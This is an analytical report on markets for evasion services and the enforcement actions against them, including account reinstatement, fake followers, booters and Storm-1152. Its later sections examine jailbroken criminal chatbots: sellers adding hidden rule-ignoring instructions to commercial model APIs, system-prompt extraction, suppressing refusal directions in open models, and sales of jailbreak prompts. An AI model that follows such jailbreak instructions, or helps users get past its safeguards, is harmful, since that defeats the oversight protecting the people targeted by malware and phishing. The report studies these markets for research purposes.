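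Meta had an unofficial route of this kind. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2022 that employees could use an internal tool, known as Oops, to recover accounts for people they knew, such as friends, relatives and business partners. Requests rose from about 22,000 in 2017 to more than 50,000 in 2020. Ordinary users couldn't use the tool themselves, so intermediaries began to charge for access. Over roughly a year, Meta fired or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors, some of them security guards, for improperly taking over accounts. Some workers had allegedly accepted thousands of dollars in bribes.

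Dismissing those workers removed some suppliers but did nothing for the people who were locked out. Four years later, other people were selling similar services. In its February 2026 announcement, Meta disclosed that it had sent legal warnings to eight former Business Partners, firms it had approved to help advertisers. They had sold "un-ban" services and rented out trusted accounts that helped clients avoid enforcement. Santa Clara County alleges that others among Meta's more than 2,000 partners openly advertise such rentals, which let scammers move from one clean account to the next.

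The trade may have shifted from bribed employees to approved outsiders, or it may have used both all along. Meta called the restoration services "phony", which suggests that some took the money and restored nothing. No researcher has tested these sellers with decoy accounts, as Mirian and colleagues did with email hijackers, so nobody knows how many deliver or what the effective price is.

For most evasion services, a company can only make the product more expensive or less reliable. With paid reinstatement, it can also remove much of the demand by letting people with real complaints reach a member of staff. Fraudsters would use the same appeal, and reviewing their cases costs money, which is presumably why platforms keep appeals automated. AI companies face a similar choice when they suspend customers automatically. Some of the forum users whom Hughes and colleagues found asking for help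 with chatbot bans may well be innocent.

### Suing the people who sell likes

The best-known case against a seller of engagement is the one against Devumi, an American company that filled more than 58,000 orders for fake Twitter followers from actors, athletes, musicians and others. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with the company and its owner in October 2019. The order banned them from selling fake influence and imposed a $2.5 million judgment, most of which the FTC suspended once the owner had paid $250,000. Devumi had been closed for about a year by then. A New York Times investigation had exposed the company and its customers in January 2018, and that publicity probably did more than the settlement to end the business.

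Facebook's suit against Social Media Series Limited, a New Zealand company that sold Instagram likes and followers, ended in the same month. Justia's *Facebook, Inc. et al v. Nollen et al* (2019) shows that the two sides agreed to an injunction and the court then dismissed the case.

A year later there was little sign that either case had deterred sellers. In autumn 2020 Bay and colleagues found that every major seller they knew of was still in business and that new ones had appeared. The three sellers they used claimed to have completed a total of more than 17 million orders. Average prices were slightly higher than in 2019 and about the same as in 2018. Most of the sellers the centre tracked were Russian and had no particular reason to fear an American court.

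In 2024 the FTC issued a general rule against fake reviews and fake indicators of social media influence, which took effect on 21 October. The rule forbids selling followers, likes or views that come from bots or hijacked accounts if the seller knew or should have known that they were fake and the buyer could use them to mislead people commercially. It also forbids businesses and influencers to buy them for that purpose. The main change is in the penalties. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act, but it can seek a penalty for each violation of a rule, up to $51,744 when this one took effect.

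The NATO centre happened to buy from sellers both before and after that date. In August and September 2024, just before the rule took effect, its researchers bought from two American sellers and found that American and British sellers were the cheapest. In autumn 2025 they again ordered from two sellers labelled as American, and an address linked to one of them had received a payment that October. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues warn that the labels may not match where a seller really is. Still, the market was evidently open to buyers a year after the rule took effect, and the prices of most baskets had changed less than in earlier years.

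The rule could matter more to customers than to sellers. An American company that buys followers has a name, an address and assets, so it is much easier to fine than a seller who takes cryptocurrency under a pseudonym. The NATO experiments would not show whether such companies have stopped buying, because the researchers place the orders themselves.

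## Payment cut-offs, seizures and arrests

Sellers to the general public usually have to accept cards, and every card payment passes through a bank that keeps records. Brand owners and researchers have used those records against sellers of counterfeit medicines and pirated software. Police have seized websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which knock a victim offline by flooding the connection with traffic. They also arrested some of the people running the sites and warned the customers. None of these sellers offered evasion services, but their cases show what happens when enforcement targets a seller's business instead of the accounts on sale.

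### How a test purchase exposes the bank

For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam emails sent between August and October 2010. They traced the links advertising medicines, replica luxury goods and software to the 45 sales organisations behind them, and then placed orders.

An online card payment involves the buyer's bank, the seller's bank, and a network such as Visa that connects them. The seller passes the buyer's card number to its own bank, which sends a request over the network asking the buyer's bank to approve the payment. The request includes a number that identifies the seller's bank, but the buyer never sees that number. The researchers therefore got their cards from a company that agreed to show them its records, and used a new card for each order so that they could match every record to a website. Of the 120 orders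 they attempted, 56 ended in a completed payment. Another 20 were approved but not completed, and approval was enough to identify the seller's bank.

Payments for the orders went to just 13 banks. Levchenko and colleagues estimated that three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts, handled payments for more than 95 percent of the goods. They could not see sales, so they weighted this estimate by the amount of spam advertising each seller.

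Other parts of the trade were concentrated too, but they were weaker chokepoints than the banks because they were easier to replace. Although one Russian company had registered almost 40 percent of the domains, a new domain cost less than a dollar in bulk, and a hijacked computer in Asia that could help host the site cost a cent or less. A new merchant account, which lets a business take card payments, took days or weeks to set up, and few banks would knowingly accept this kind of customer.

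A seller who lost a bank often still had money held there. Banks that serve risky merchants commonly hold back 10 percent of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover charges that customers later dispute. Under a 180-day rule, a seller taking $500,000 a month would have $300,000 held back, and could lose all of it if someone complained to the bank about illegal sales.

### What happened when brand owners complained

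Levchenko and colleagues doubted that anyone could pressure the sellers' banks fast enough, and suggested instead that American banks refuse to pay those banks for certain kinds of goods. Brand owners pressured the sellers' banks anyway, with help from the card networks. In 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods and raised its fines. A brand owner could now buy something from a suspect site and send the evidence to the network, which would trace the account and tell the seller's bank to act.

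For *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) placed 429 successful orders over two years with 40 sales organisations, 25 of which sold medicines and 15 software. They also obtained details of about 170 complaints against sellers' accounts. In all but a handful of cases, the seller stopped using the account within 30 days.

Sellers abandon accounts for ordinary reasons as well, so the useful comparison is what happened next. For each abandoned account, the researchers looked at their next order from the same seller:

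| Result of the next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks. The evidence that complaints stopped sales is much weaker, because the last row hardly differs between the two groups. Among medicine sellers, orders failed less often after a complaint (13 percent) than without one (18 percent). Among software sellers, orders failed more often after a complaint (38 percent against 18), but the 38 percent is only 6 of 16 accounts.

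The evidence that the software campaign worked comes more from what sellers told each other. In November 2011 a large software company began complaining about every seller it could find, and then about each new account those sellers opened. One sales organisation told its spammers that it was closing while it looked for another bank. Soon afterwards a member of a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software programmes had closed. That was an exaggeration, since the researchers could still buy from some, but it fits the many refused payments they encountered.

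McCoy and colleagues thought the persistence of complaints made the difference. A bank that specialises in risky customers can tolerate an occasional complaint, but it has no reason to take on a client whose every account brings one within weeks. The medicine trade was larger and more profitable, and complaints against it were less consistent, but even there one spammer wrote in March 2012 that Visa was "burning us with napalm."

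Google (2015) later listed the disruption of payments for illegal pharmacies and counterfeit software among the successes of its academic partners. This praise is not a second test of that line of research.

### How sellers responded, and what cryptocurrency changed

Sellers tried to keep investigators from making purchases. Fourteen medicine sellers telephoned customers to confirm their orders, and others asked for a scan of a driving licence or a prescription. The checks also put off real customers. A spammer whose sales organisation had begun to demand photo ID complained that new customers cancelled as soon as they found out, and another said that only about 10 percent of orders were going through. Some sellers stopped accepting new customers, which could mean losing most of their business, since earlier work on the same trade had found that repeat orders made up only about 30 percent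 of sales.

Only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of that brand, so two software sellers stopped selling the complaining company's products and kept selling other companies'. Their banks continued to process the payments. Some medicine sellers similarly began to offer drugs under generic names, at the risk that customers would not recognise them.

Others disguised what they were selling. In 2010, close to 90 percent of medicine payments carried the correct code for the type of goods, but by the last two months of the study, nearly 70 percent carried a false one, such as groceries or cosmetics. One software seller ran its payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. These arrangements kept sales going but were fragile, because many banks close such accounts as soon as they learn of them, without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

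A seller who accepts only cryptocurrency has no merchant account to lose. Software sellers tried both PayPal and Bitcoin, but neither worked, according to McCoy and colleagues. The sellers' customers were ordinary people with payment cards, who could easily shop elsewhere.

Many customers of denial-of-service sites also refused to switch to cryptocurrency, though they might seem more likely to own it. After PayPal closed accounts belonging to vDOS, one of the largest such services, only 11 percent of the customers who had been paying by PayPal moved to Bitcoin, according to a study cited in *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues). The paper adds that vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) also concluded that cutting off payments limited these sellers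 and made it riskier for them to accept money.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that denial-of-service sellers have since largely moved from cards to cryptocurrency because of such interventions. Cutting off card payments can therefore drive away most of a seller's casual customers, but probably only once, because a seller who has rebuilt the business around people willing to pay in cryptocurrency has much less to lose the next time. The 11 percent figure is also about a decade old, and more people know how to use cryptocurrency now.

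### Five drops in attack numbers

Booters, which are sites that sell denial-of-service attacks, typically charge $10 to $20 a month. Buyers need no technical skill, and many use the attacks to knock opponents out of online games, so they are more like people who want a cheap chatbot subscription than like professional spammers.

Booters are also unusually easy to study, because their attacks leave traces. Many amplify an attack by bouncing traffic off badly configured servers. Collier and colleagues had five years of data from decoy versions of these servers, which recorded each attack's target. They also used the running totals that booters display on their websites to impress customers.

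Attacks were growing over time and varied with the school holidays, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. The researchers fitted a model that separates the long-term trend, the time of year and the effect of each intervention. In a model of this kind, the percentage effect comes from

change in attacks = e^β − 1

where β is the estimate for the weeks after the intervention. For the FBI's operation in December 2018, β was −0.393, which means 32 percent fewer attacks than expected. The model found five significant drops:

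| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

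The researchers looked for drops first and then matched them to events, which makes it easier to credit the wrong cause. For example, the 13-week drop they matched to the forum closure includes December 2016, when police in an international operation arrested 34 people and cautioned 101, mostly booter customers. The model can't separate the effects of the closure and the operation.

The 40 percent fall after the Mirai sentencing is the largest in the table, but Collier and colleagues put little weight on it because other disruptions were happening at the same time and the size of the fall varied a lot between countries. Other well-publicised court cases had no visible effect. Attacks did not drop significantly in the model after a British court sent the operator of another booter to a young offenders' institution in April 2017, or after the vDOS operators were arrested in September 2016.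 Collier and colleagues concluded that news of a sentence has no consistent effect on attacks.

Seizing Webstresser reduced attacks, but the drop began two weeks later and lasted only three weeks. Several smaller booters disappeared with it, apparently because they had been reselling its attacks. In the Netherlands, attacks more than doubled, probably as revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

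The effects of the broader actions lasted longer, and the researchers suggest this was because customers struggled to find another working booter. After the forum closed its section, part of the market moved to a new forum, which gathered almost 800 members before it closed in April 2018. Booters also set up their own chat channels on Discord and Telegram. The December 2018 seizures closed two of the three largest booters, and the third took about 60 percent of the market as it recovered. One of the seized booters returned in March under a similar name.

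The decoy servers missed some of the recovery. From March 2019 they recorded a flat trend while the booters' own totals kept rising. Collier and colleagues believed that booters were switching to networks of hijacked computers, which attack the victim directly and so bypass the decoys. Anyone relying on the decoys alone would have wrongly concluded that attacks had fallen for good.

### Adverts that warned customers

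From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought adverts on Google. People in Britain who searched for booters saw a warning that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

Attackers often target people in their own country, so Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American victims. They indexed the number of attacks in each country to 100 in June 2016 and measured the slope of each line. During 2017 the slopes were 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope fell to −0.1. British attacks stayed flat until August 2018 and then began to grow again.

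The adverts probably worked because many customers thought booters were legal. Operators describe their sites as tools for testing customers' own servers, and people on hacking forums repeated the claim. A warning can correct that belief before a new customer pays. It would do less to deter people who already know they are breaking the rules, such as advertisers who pay for cloaking.

The comparison covers one country and one campaign, and the adverts coincided with other enforcement in Britain. The vDOS sentencing took place there in December 2017, and British police arrested an alleged Webstresser administrator in April. Vu and colleagues report that similar adverts in other European countries had mixed short-term results.

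### Seizures in two waves

In December 2022 American, British and Dutch police tried again on a larger scale. They seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating, and arrested seven people. In May 2023 they seized another 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which they had already seized before. Vu and colleagues had helped to pick the targets and hosted the page shown on the seized sites, so they could watch customers arrive and leave.

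After the first wave, 23 of the 48 booters never came back. The other 25 returned on new domains, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters in the second wave returned, typically within two days. The median time from registering a new domain to having a working site fell from eight hours to two. Operators also relied less on American companies, which had registered 88 percent of the domains police seized in the first wave and 69 percent in the second.

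The sites received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day before the seizures. Two weeks later, their replacements received about 5,000 a day, although the new addresses usually looked almost the same as the old ones.

Attacks fell on all four of the researchers' measures. The last column below comes from applying the formula above to their published estimates:

| Source of data | Attacks a week before | Attacks a week after | Fall after allowing for trend and season |
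|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge's decoy servers | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| A second set of decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| NETSCOUT, a network security firm (attack types booters favour) | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| The booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

Vu and colleagues summarise the fall as 20 to 40 percent, but their estimates are consistent with anything from 13 to 43 percent. The booters' own totals are hundreds of times higher than anyone else's and are useful only for showing whether the numbers rose or fell. The effect ended within about six weeks on every measure, and the second wave had no significant effect on any measure.

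Even the first-wave figures may overstate the effect of the seizures. Attacks often dip around Christmas, and two of the four sources show a significant fall in December 2021, when police seized nothing. The researchers treat the 2022 drop as the combined effect of the holiday and the seizures.

Visits to the seized booters stayed low while attacks recovered, so old or new customers must have found other suppliers. At least a quarter of visitors to seized sites tried more than one of them, which suggests they already knew of alternatives. Two large booters, which together claimed more than half of all attacks, survived both waves. Unlike the surviving leader in 2018, they didn't absorb the displaced customers, and small new booters accounted for most of the recovery.

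Police also tried to make customers distrust the market. The National Crime Agency set up fake booters that looked genuine until a customer registered, and then displayed a warning. At their peak, on 30 December 2022, they received 1,234 visits, about a third as many as the real seized and returned sites combined. Traffic dried up within about a week. But according to *Taking Down Booters*, a post by the Cambridge researchers on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the larger aim was to make people wonder whether the next booter they signed up for belonged to the police. In effect, the agency was adding to the tax that Herley and Florêncio said swindlers impose on criminal purchases.

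Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest on a large hacking forum than five years earlier, and far fewer people claiming that booters were legal. Some operators quit, and one advertised his source code for sale and then offered his services as a freelance programmer. But the trade survived, and police seized another 27 booters in December 2024.

### Microsoft and Storm-1152

Storm-1152 is Microsoft's name for a group that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting the gateway services to cybercrime* (2023), three men in Vietnam ran it openly, with video tutorials and customer support. The group created about 750 million accounts for sale and earned millions of dollars. A total of $10 million, for example, would be little more than a cent per account. The group also sold ways to bypass CAPTCHAs to people who wanted accounts on other platforms.

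The harm extended beyond Microsoft. Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud* describes a large business customer that offered free trials. So many fake accounts signed up that the customer's systems failed, and in March 2023 it blocked all new sign-ups from Outlook and Hotmail addresses, which also shut out genuine users.

On 7 December 2023 a New York court let the company seize the group's American infrastructure and take its websites offline. Investigators had built the case partly on test purchases, as the brand owners had done. The company also named the three men publicly and referred them to American law enforcement.

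Attempts to open Microsoft accounts fell by about 60 percent immediately after the seizure. The company later judged that at least 60 percent of sign-ups had been abusive, so the seizure seems to have stopped most bulk registration. This was almost the reverse of Twitter's 2013 purge, which removed accounts that merchants had in stock. The group lost its shop and its tools, but the accounts it had already sold presumably kept working until Microsoft found them.

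Storm-1152 came back with a new website aimed specifically at the CAPTCHAs that protect Microsoft sign-ups, and Microsoft filed a second lawsuit in July 2024 to take control of the site. The group had rebuilt at least part of its business within seven months. Yet one of Microsoft's lawyers said that the group's activity had fallen to "almost zero for quite some time" after the first lawsuit. Both could be true if the group was quiet for several months before it returned, but Microsoft gives no dates or monthly figures that would confirm this. It also does not report whether other merchants took on Storm-1152's customers.

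The lawsuits also left the three men free to try again, since a court in New York can seize a domain but can't easily reach someone in Vietnam. Microsoft doesn't report an arrest in either of its accounts. Arkose Labs, which supplies the CAPTCHAs, says the group returned with more sophisticated software and tried to recruit AI engineers. Arkose sells the defence against that software, so it has some interest in making the software sound formidable. Microsoft has since filed a similar lawsuit against Storm-2139, a group it accuses of selling access to AI through stolen keys.

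### Which actions worked best

None of these studies measured the effective price. Booters that returned often gave subscribers a few free days to make up for the interruption, so a customer who found the new address had lost very little. The remaining tests allow a rough comparison:

| Action | Volume | Duration | Where the activity went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints against every software seller, from 2011 | No sales figures; sellers reported widespread closures | Unclear; some were still trying new banks in 2012 | Other banks, other firms' accounts, other brands |
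| Forum closure, 2016 | Down 30% | 13 weeks | A smaller forum and private chat channels |
| Search adverts, 2017–18 | Growth stopped | 7 to 8 months | Not measured |
| Seizures and arrests, December 2018 | Down 32% | 10 weeks | Mainly one surviving booter |
| Seizures and arrests, December 2022 | Down 13% to 43% | Up to 6 weeks | Small new booters |
| Storm-1152 seizure, 2023 | Sign-up attempts down about 60% | Group back within 7 months | Its own new site; rivals not measured |
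| Webstresser seizure, 2018 | Down 21% | 3 weeks | Other booters |
| Repeat seizures, May 2023 | No clear change | None | The same booters on new domains |

Persistent complaints to banks are probably the most effective of these actions, because they are the only one that seems to have worked better with repetition. Each lost bank cost the seller money and made the next bank warier. Repeated seizures of booter domains became less effective, because domains are cheap and operators had learned to replace them within hours. However, complaints only work if the seller depends on card payments and the complainant keeps filing them.

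Broad disruption ranks next, since the forum closure and the December 2018 operation each suppressed attacks for about three months, more than three times as long as the Webstresser seizure. The search adverts lasted longer still and cost almost nothing, but they stopped growth without reducing attacks, and later trials make it doubtful that they would work everywhere. The action against Storm-1152 could rank near the top or well below it, depending on how long "quite some time" was.

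The order is uncertain because the studies measured different things, so equal percentage drops are not equivalent. McCoy and colleagues recorded whether their own orders went through, and some sellers may have refused them because they recognised them as investigators. The booter studies counted attacks, so a few heavy customers could outweigh many who quit. The 60 percent fall for Storm-1152 is in attempts to register, and the figure comes from the company that brought the lawsuit.

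The effect of arrests is the hardest to isolate, because police usually made them on the same day as seizures. The arrest of the vDOS operators came closest to a test of arrests alone, and it produced no detectable fall in attacks. Collier and colleagues leave open whether a mass seizure needs arrests to work.

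## Chatbots sold to criminals

Since 2023, sellers have offered chatbots that will write malware or phishing emails without refusing. They sell mostly to the same sort of unskilled customer who rents a booter. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* dates the first well-known one, WormGPT, to June 2023. It closed within a few months, after the security journalist Brian Krebs identified its creator, but other sellers took over the name. The Russian technology press mentioned a service called WormGPT as recently as December 2026.

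### Fourteen services and 198 free chatbots

The best early evidence comes from *Malla* (2024) by Lin, Liao and colleagues, who use the word to mean a malicious application built on a language model. They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. Only 25 listings advertised a criminal chatbot, and together they offered 14 services from 11 sellers.

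Of the study's 212 services, 198 (93 percent) were free chatbots that people had set up on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites for hosting custom chatbots. The researchers found eight underlying models: four from OpenAI, two from Anthropic, and two uncensored models that anyone could download. They also recovered 182 jailbreak prompts. Most were public, but to get 52 of them the researchers had to trick a chatbot into revealing its hidden instructions.

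Advertised prices ran from $0.78 for 50 messages to $199 a month. One seller charged about $65 a month and another a flat $150. The researchers paid for at least ten services and received seven, so each delivered service cost about 1.4 times the list price on average. They got two more as free samples. WormGPT and the $199 service were among the three that took the money and sent nothing. Another seller refused to deal with them after they asked about the product's performance.

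A seller's pricing was a fair guide to whether the product existed. The researchers obtained working copies of all six services sold for a one-off or per-message price, but only three of the eight sold by monthly subscription. Scammers may prefer subscriptions because they bring in more money up front, but 14 services are too few to establish a rule.

Lin and colleagues traced $28,325 paid to two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023. That is more than the average merchant in the 2013 Twitter study made from Twitter accounts in a year. The 84 payments are hard to interpret because the 27 in Bitcoin averaged $992, far more than a month's subscription, while the 57 in Ethereum averaged $27, far less than one. Lin and colleagues say the amounts matched the seller's prices but give no breakdown.

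Some of the money probably came from people who never got a chatbot. The researchers paid and received nothing, and forum users complained of the same thing. Payments also continued into September, although Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) dates the closure to August.

### What the chatbots could do

The researchers took 31 requests from sellers' adverts and gave each one three times to each of the nine services they had obtained. They checked whether the resulting code compiled into a program and whether VirusTotal, a website that scans files, flagged it as malware.

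The best service produced code that compiled 67 percent of the time, and none of that code triggered an alert. The rate for the worst service was 5 percent. Price was a poor guide to quality, since the rate was 57 percent for a service with a one-time price of $10 and 22 percent for one that cost $120 a month.

Two services charged by the message. One charged 1.6 cents and its code compiled 65 percent of the time, so a program that compiled cost about 2.4 cents. The other charged 10 cents and its code compiled 21 percent of the time, so a program that compiled cost 48 cents. The second service's price was about six times the first's per message, but twenty times the first's per program that compiled.

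The services wrote 50 programs to exploit two known flaws in a real piece of software. Twenty-two compiled, but none of those worked. The researchers then tried 39 compiled programs, including those 22, on a training system deliberately built with simple weaknesses, and seven succeeded.

The chatbots' phishing emails were also mediocre. In a survey of 83 people, participants recognised 78 percent of them as phishing, compared with 69 percent of phishing emails that criminals had written before such chatbots existed. Participants were suspicious in general, and also mistook more than a third of genuine emails for phishing. The researchers searched 71 recent phishing emails and about 36,000 phishing pages for the chatbots' output and found no close match.

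All these results are for models from 2023. They are weak evidence of what a jailbroken model can do now, but they show how much sellers exaggerated at the time.

Lin and colleagues also argue that the chatbots undercut traditional malware sellers. They compare the chatbots with a single worm, advertised at $399, twice the $199 price of the most expensive chatbot. But the worm was a finished program, while the $199 was for one month of a service that was never delivered. A customer who needed working malware might reasonably have paid for the worm.

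### How sellers build them

Many sellers offer a commercial model with a jailbreak added. The seller rents the model through its API, which lets other companies' software use it, and adds hidden instructions to each request telling the model to ignore its rules. The customer sees only the seller's website or Telegram bot. This takes little skill or equipment, and the seller gets a better model than most criminals could run themselves. But the business depends on the model's provider, which can close the seller's account or train the model to resist that jailbreak.

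The 2023 services show how serious that dependence can be. Of the seven whose underlying model the researchers identified, six ran on OpenAI's. Three of those six used old models that refused so few requests that the sellers didn't need a jailbreak. All three stopped working when OpenAI retired those models on 4 January 2024. Two other services disappeared when their websites closed. By March 2024, only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained still worked, but 24 of the 25 original adverts were still online, so a count of adverts would have missed these losses.

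Other sellers download an uncensored model and run it on their own or rented computers, where no AI company can switch it off. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one seller was marketing a subscription to such a model in August 2026 as an alternative to jailbreaks. The seller claimed that the model was proprietary and had 120 billion parameters. The security firm Sophos thought, with low confidence, that it was probably a version of Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba gives away. Sophos asked the cheapest tier for simple malware and received source code, which it didn't run.

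An uncensored model lasts longer than a jailbreak, but it costs more to run and is usually weaker than the best commercial models. Customers can also download it themselves, so the seller is charging for convenience.

Some sellers advertise chatbots that don't exist. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security research group, tried to buy a well-known criminal chatbot from its developer over Telegram. After long negotiations, they received a username and password that didn't work. The developer then asked for cryptocurrency to pay for software that would break into his own login page. Several other customers had lost money to him.

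Cisco Talos concluded that many criminals jailbreak mainstream chatbots themselves because they can't trust the sellers and lack the hardware to run a good uncensored model. Fraud by sellers acts as the tax on criminal purchases that Herley and Florêncio describe. If half the services on sale are frauds, buyers spend an average of $100 to get one working $50 subscription, so an evening's search for a free jailbreak makes more sense.

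### Competing with free models

People who know how to run a model at home have even less reason to pay. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to count the uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. There were too many to test one by one, so they looked for models likely to be uncensored because their developers had trained them on data stripped of refusals or derived them from other uncensored models. Starting from about 1,200 known examples, their software identified 11,598. They tested a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored.

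About three-quarters of the 11,598 models were compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware, so the number of distinct models is much smaller. Most were not made for crime. The study includes general-purpose models that nobody had trained to refuse requests, one with more than 19 million downloads. Of 52 web applications built on uncensored models, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code.

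Removing a model's refusals also takes few resources. Developers had made 548 of the models by finding and suppressing the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing, a method that needs no retraining. The altered models answered 68 percent of harmful test requests, compared with 13 percent for the originals.

The most important evidence on the paid trade comes from three underground forums, where researchers found 32 posts about uncensored models among 16,106. About 20 promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a free substitute for services like WormGPT, and one shared a ready-made program. Hughes and colleagues also saw many forum users asking for free access to criminal chatbots. Twelve posts can't show how many people followed the advice, but the free alternative helps explain why the main customers are beginners who don't want to jailbreak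 a model or run their own, as the Russian technology site CNews reported in December 2026.

Sources disagree about how much a criminal loses by using a free model. The forum users in Hughes and colleagues' study were unimpressed by local models, but Risky Business' *Open weight model advances make the Mythos debate moot* (2026) argues that routine hacking no longer needs the best models. It describes an attacker who gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 vague, unskilled instructions and let them do most of the work. It also suggests, without testing the idea, that a free Qwen model could now do the same. But downloadable models improve every few months, so findings about their weaknesses quickly go out of date.

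### The market in 2026

The trade looks more professional than it is, according to Rapid7's June 2026 review. Sellers offer subscriptions, support channels and promises of privacy, but most products are wrappers around commercial models, altered versions of free ones, or old services under new names. Buyers at the low end of the market often use free tools or stolen accounts. Services now called WormGPT share no code with the original, and many pass requests to xAI's Grok or Mistral's Mixtral.

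Two investigations found sellers lying about where their models came from. TrendAI, a security company, reviewed a $300-a-month service whose developer claimed to have built its models and to run them on dedicated servers. In February 2026, Google reported that the service relied on jailbroken commercial models. Customers who paid extra for privacy were therefore sending their requests to the companies they wanted to avoid.

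In August 2026, ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* examined a service whose operators insisted it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API." The site's code listed its suppliers, with links to the pages where the operators paid their bills, and gave xAI as the main supplier for all chats. When the researchers asked the chatbot to drop its persona and identify itself, it answered that it was Grok 4. The code listed versions of Grok 3 instead, but both pieces of evidence point to xAI.

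The same code also listed Anthropic's Claude for long documents. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) notes that the chatbot's answers didn't confirm the use of Claude, and that the code didn't show how the operators had got access to it.

ThreatDown presents the service as evidence that anyone can now buy advanced AI for crime at the price of a Netflix subscription. Judging by the operators' own statistics, the business seems much smaller than that implies. They claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. At the advertised 10 cents a message, they would have earned $1,840 if users had paid for every message. Either most users tried the free tier and left, or the numbers are false, in which case the operators probably inflated them.

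The WormGPT service in CNews's report, which ran on a small free model from Mistral, had a similar problem. Only about 200 of its more than 4,000 registered accounts had paid. At the usual price of $20 to $50 a month, 200 subscribers would bring in $4,000 to $10,000 a month. That may be a good income for one person, but it is small by the standards of cybercrime.

Advertised prices vary so much that they are hard to compare. The lowest subscription price reported in 2026 was $8 a month (Antipov, *ChatGPT для плохих парней*, 2026).

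| Reported | Advertised monthly price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $65 to $199 | Lin and colleagues |
| 2025 | €60 to €100 | The Record |
| August 2026 | $8 | Antipov |
| August 2026 | $12.99 to $99 | ThreatDown |
| September 2026 | $22 to $75 | Markovic |
| December 2026 | Usually $20 to $50; premium $200 to $350 | CNews |

The cheapest subscriptions seem to have become cheaper, but this may only reflect how sellers package them. The $12.99 plan covers about 200 messages, or 6.5 cents each, which is between the 1.6 and 10 cents that the two per-message services charged in 2023. The models are also far better now, so each message is more useful. Prices can vary even for one seller. The service Sophos examined cost $35 to $75 on a forum and $22 to about $47 on its own website. Rapid7 warns that all such prices are rough, because takedowns, fraud and rebranding keep changing them.

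Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the threat they describe. ThreatDown is the business arm of the security software company Malwarebytes, and its article uses the warning "You have six months to prepare" to promote a downloadable report. The figures in CNews come from two Russian security firms. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, covers a talk by an executive at Halcyon, another security company, about a surge in AI crime tools on the dark web.

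Academic work gives a less dramatic picture. Hughes and colleagues found that developers had advertised new criminal models on most of the major forums until late 2024, which implies that such adverts became less common afterwards. People who posted excitedly about these tools mostly got very general answers about illegal topics. Both accounts could be right if sellers moved from forums to Telegram and ordinary websites, as the seller ThreatDown examined had done. But security firms rarely publish how many services they looked at or how they chose them, so a claim that the market is surging is hard to check. Their technical findings are more reliable. For example, anyone could have inspected the code on the site ThreatDown studied.

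### Jailbreaks on their own

Some sellers offer only the jailbreak, which the buyer uses in an ordinary chatbot account. The security firm ZeroFox looked for these offers in June 2026, a week after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and found none on Telegram for either model. Its *Flash Report* describes a seller who claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, including Claude Opus 4.8, but listed no prices.

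The lack of offers for the newest models is weak evidence that they were harder to jailbreak. ZeroFox stopped collecting data on 16 June, seven days after the release. On 12 June, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, so many potential sellers and customers would have been unable to test a jailbreak on them.

The day after the release, a member of a Russian-language forum claimed to have got past some of Fable 5's restrictions and also posted the full jailbreak for free, with an explanation and a demonstration. ZeroFox doesn't say whether it worked. A seller can't charge much for something that others post for free. The only price information in ZeroFox's report is a forum member's remark that Telegram channels sell jailbreaks cheaply.

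The 2023 evidence also suggests that prices were low. Two of the 14 services in *Malla*, both of which relied on jailbreak prompts, cost ten of a forum's own tokens, well below the price of most subscriptions. More expensive services weren't necessarily original. The hidden instructions behind the $65 service closely resembled a jailbreak already on a public website, and the researchers found that free public jailbreaks could produce output very similar to that of the paid services.

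### Who does what

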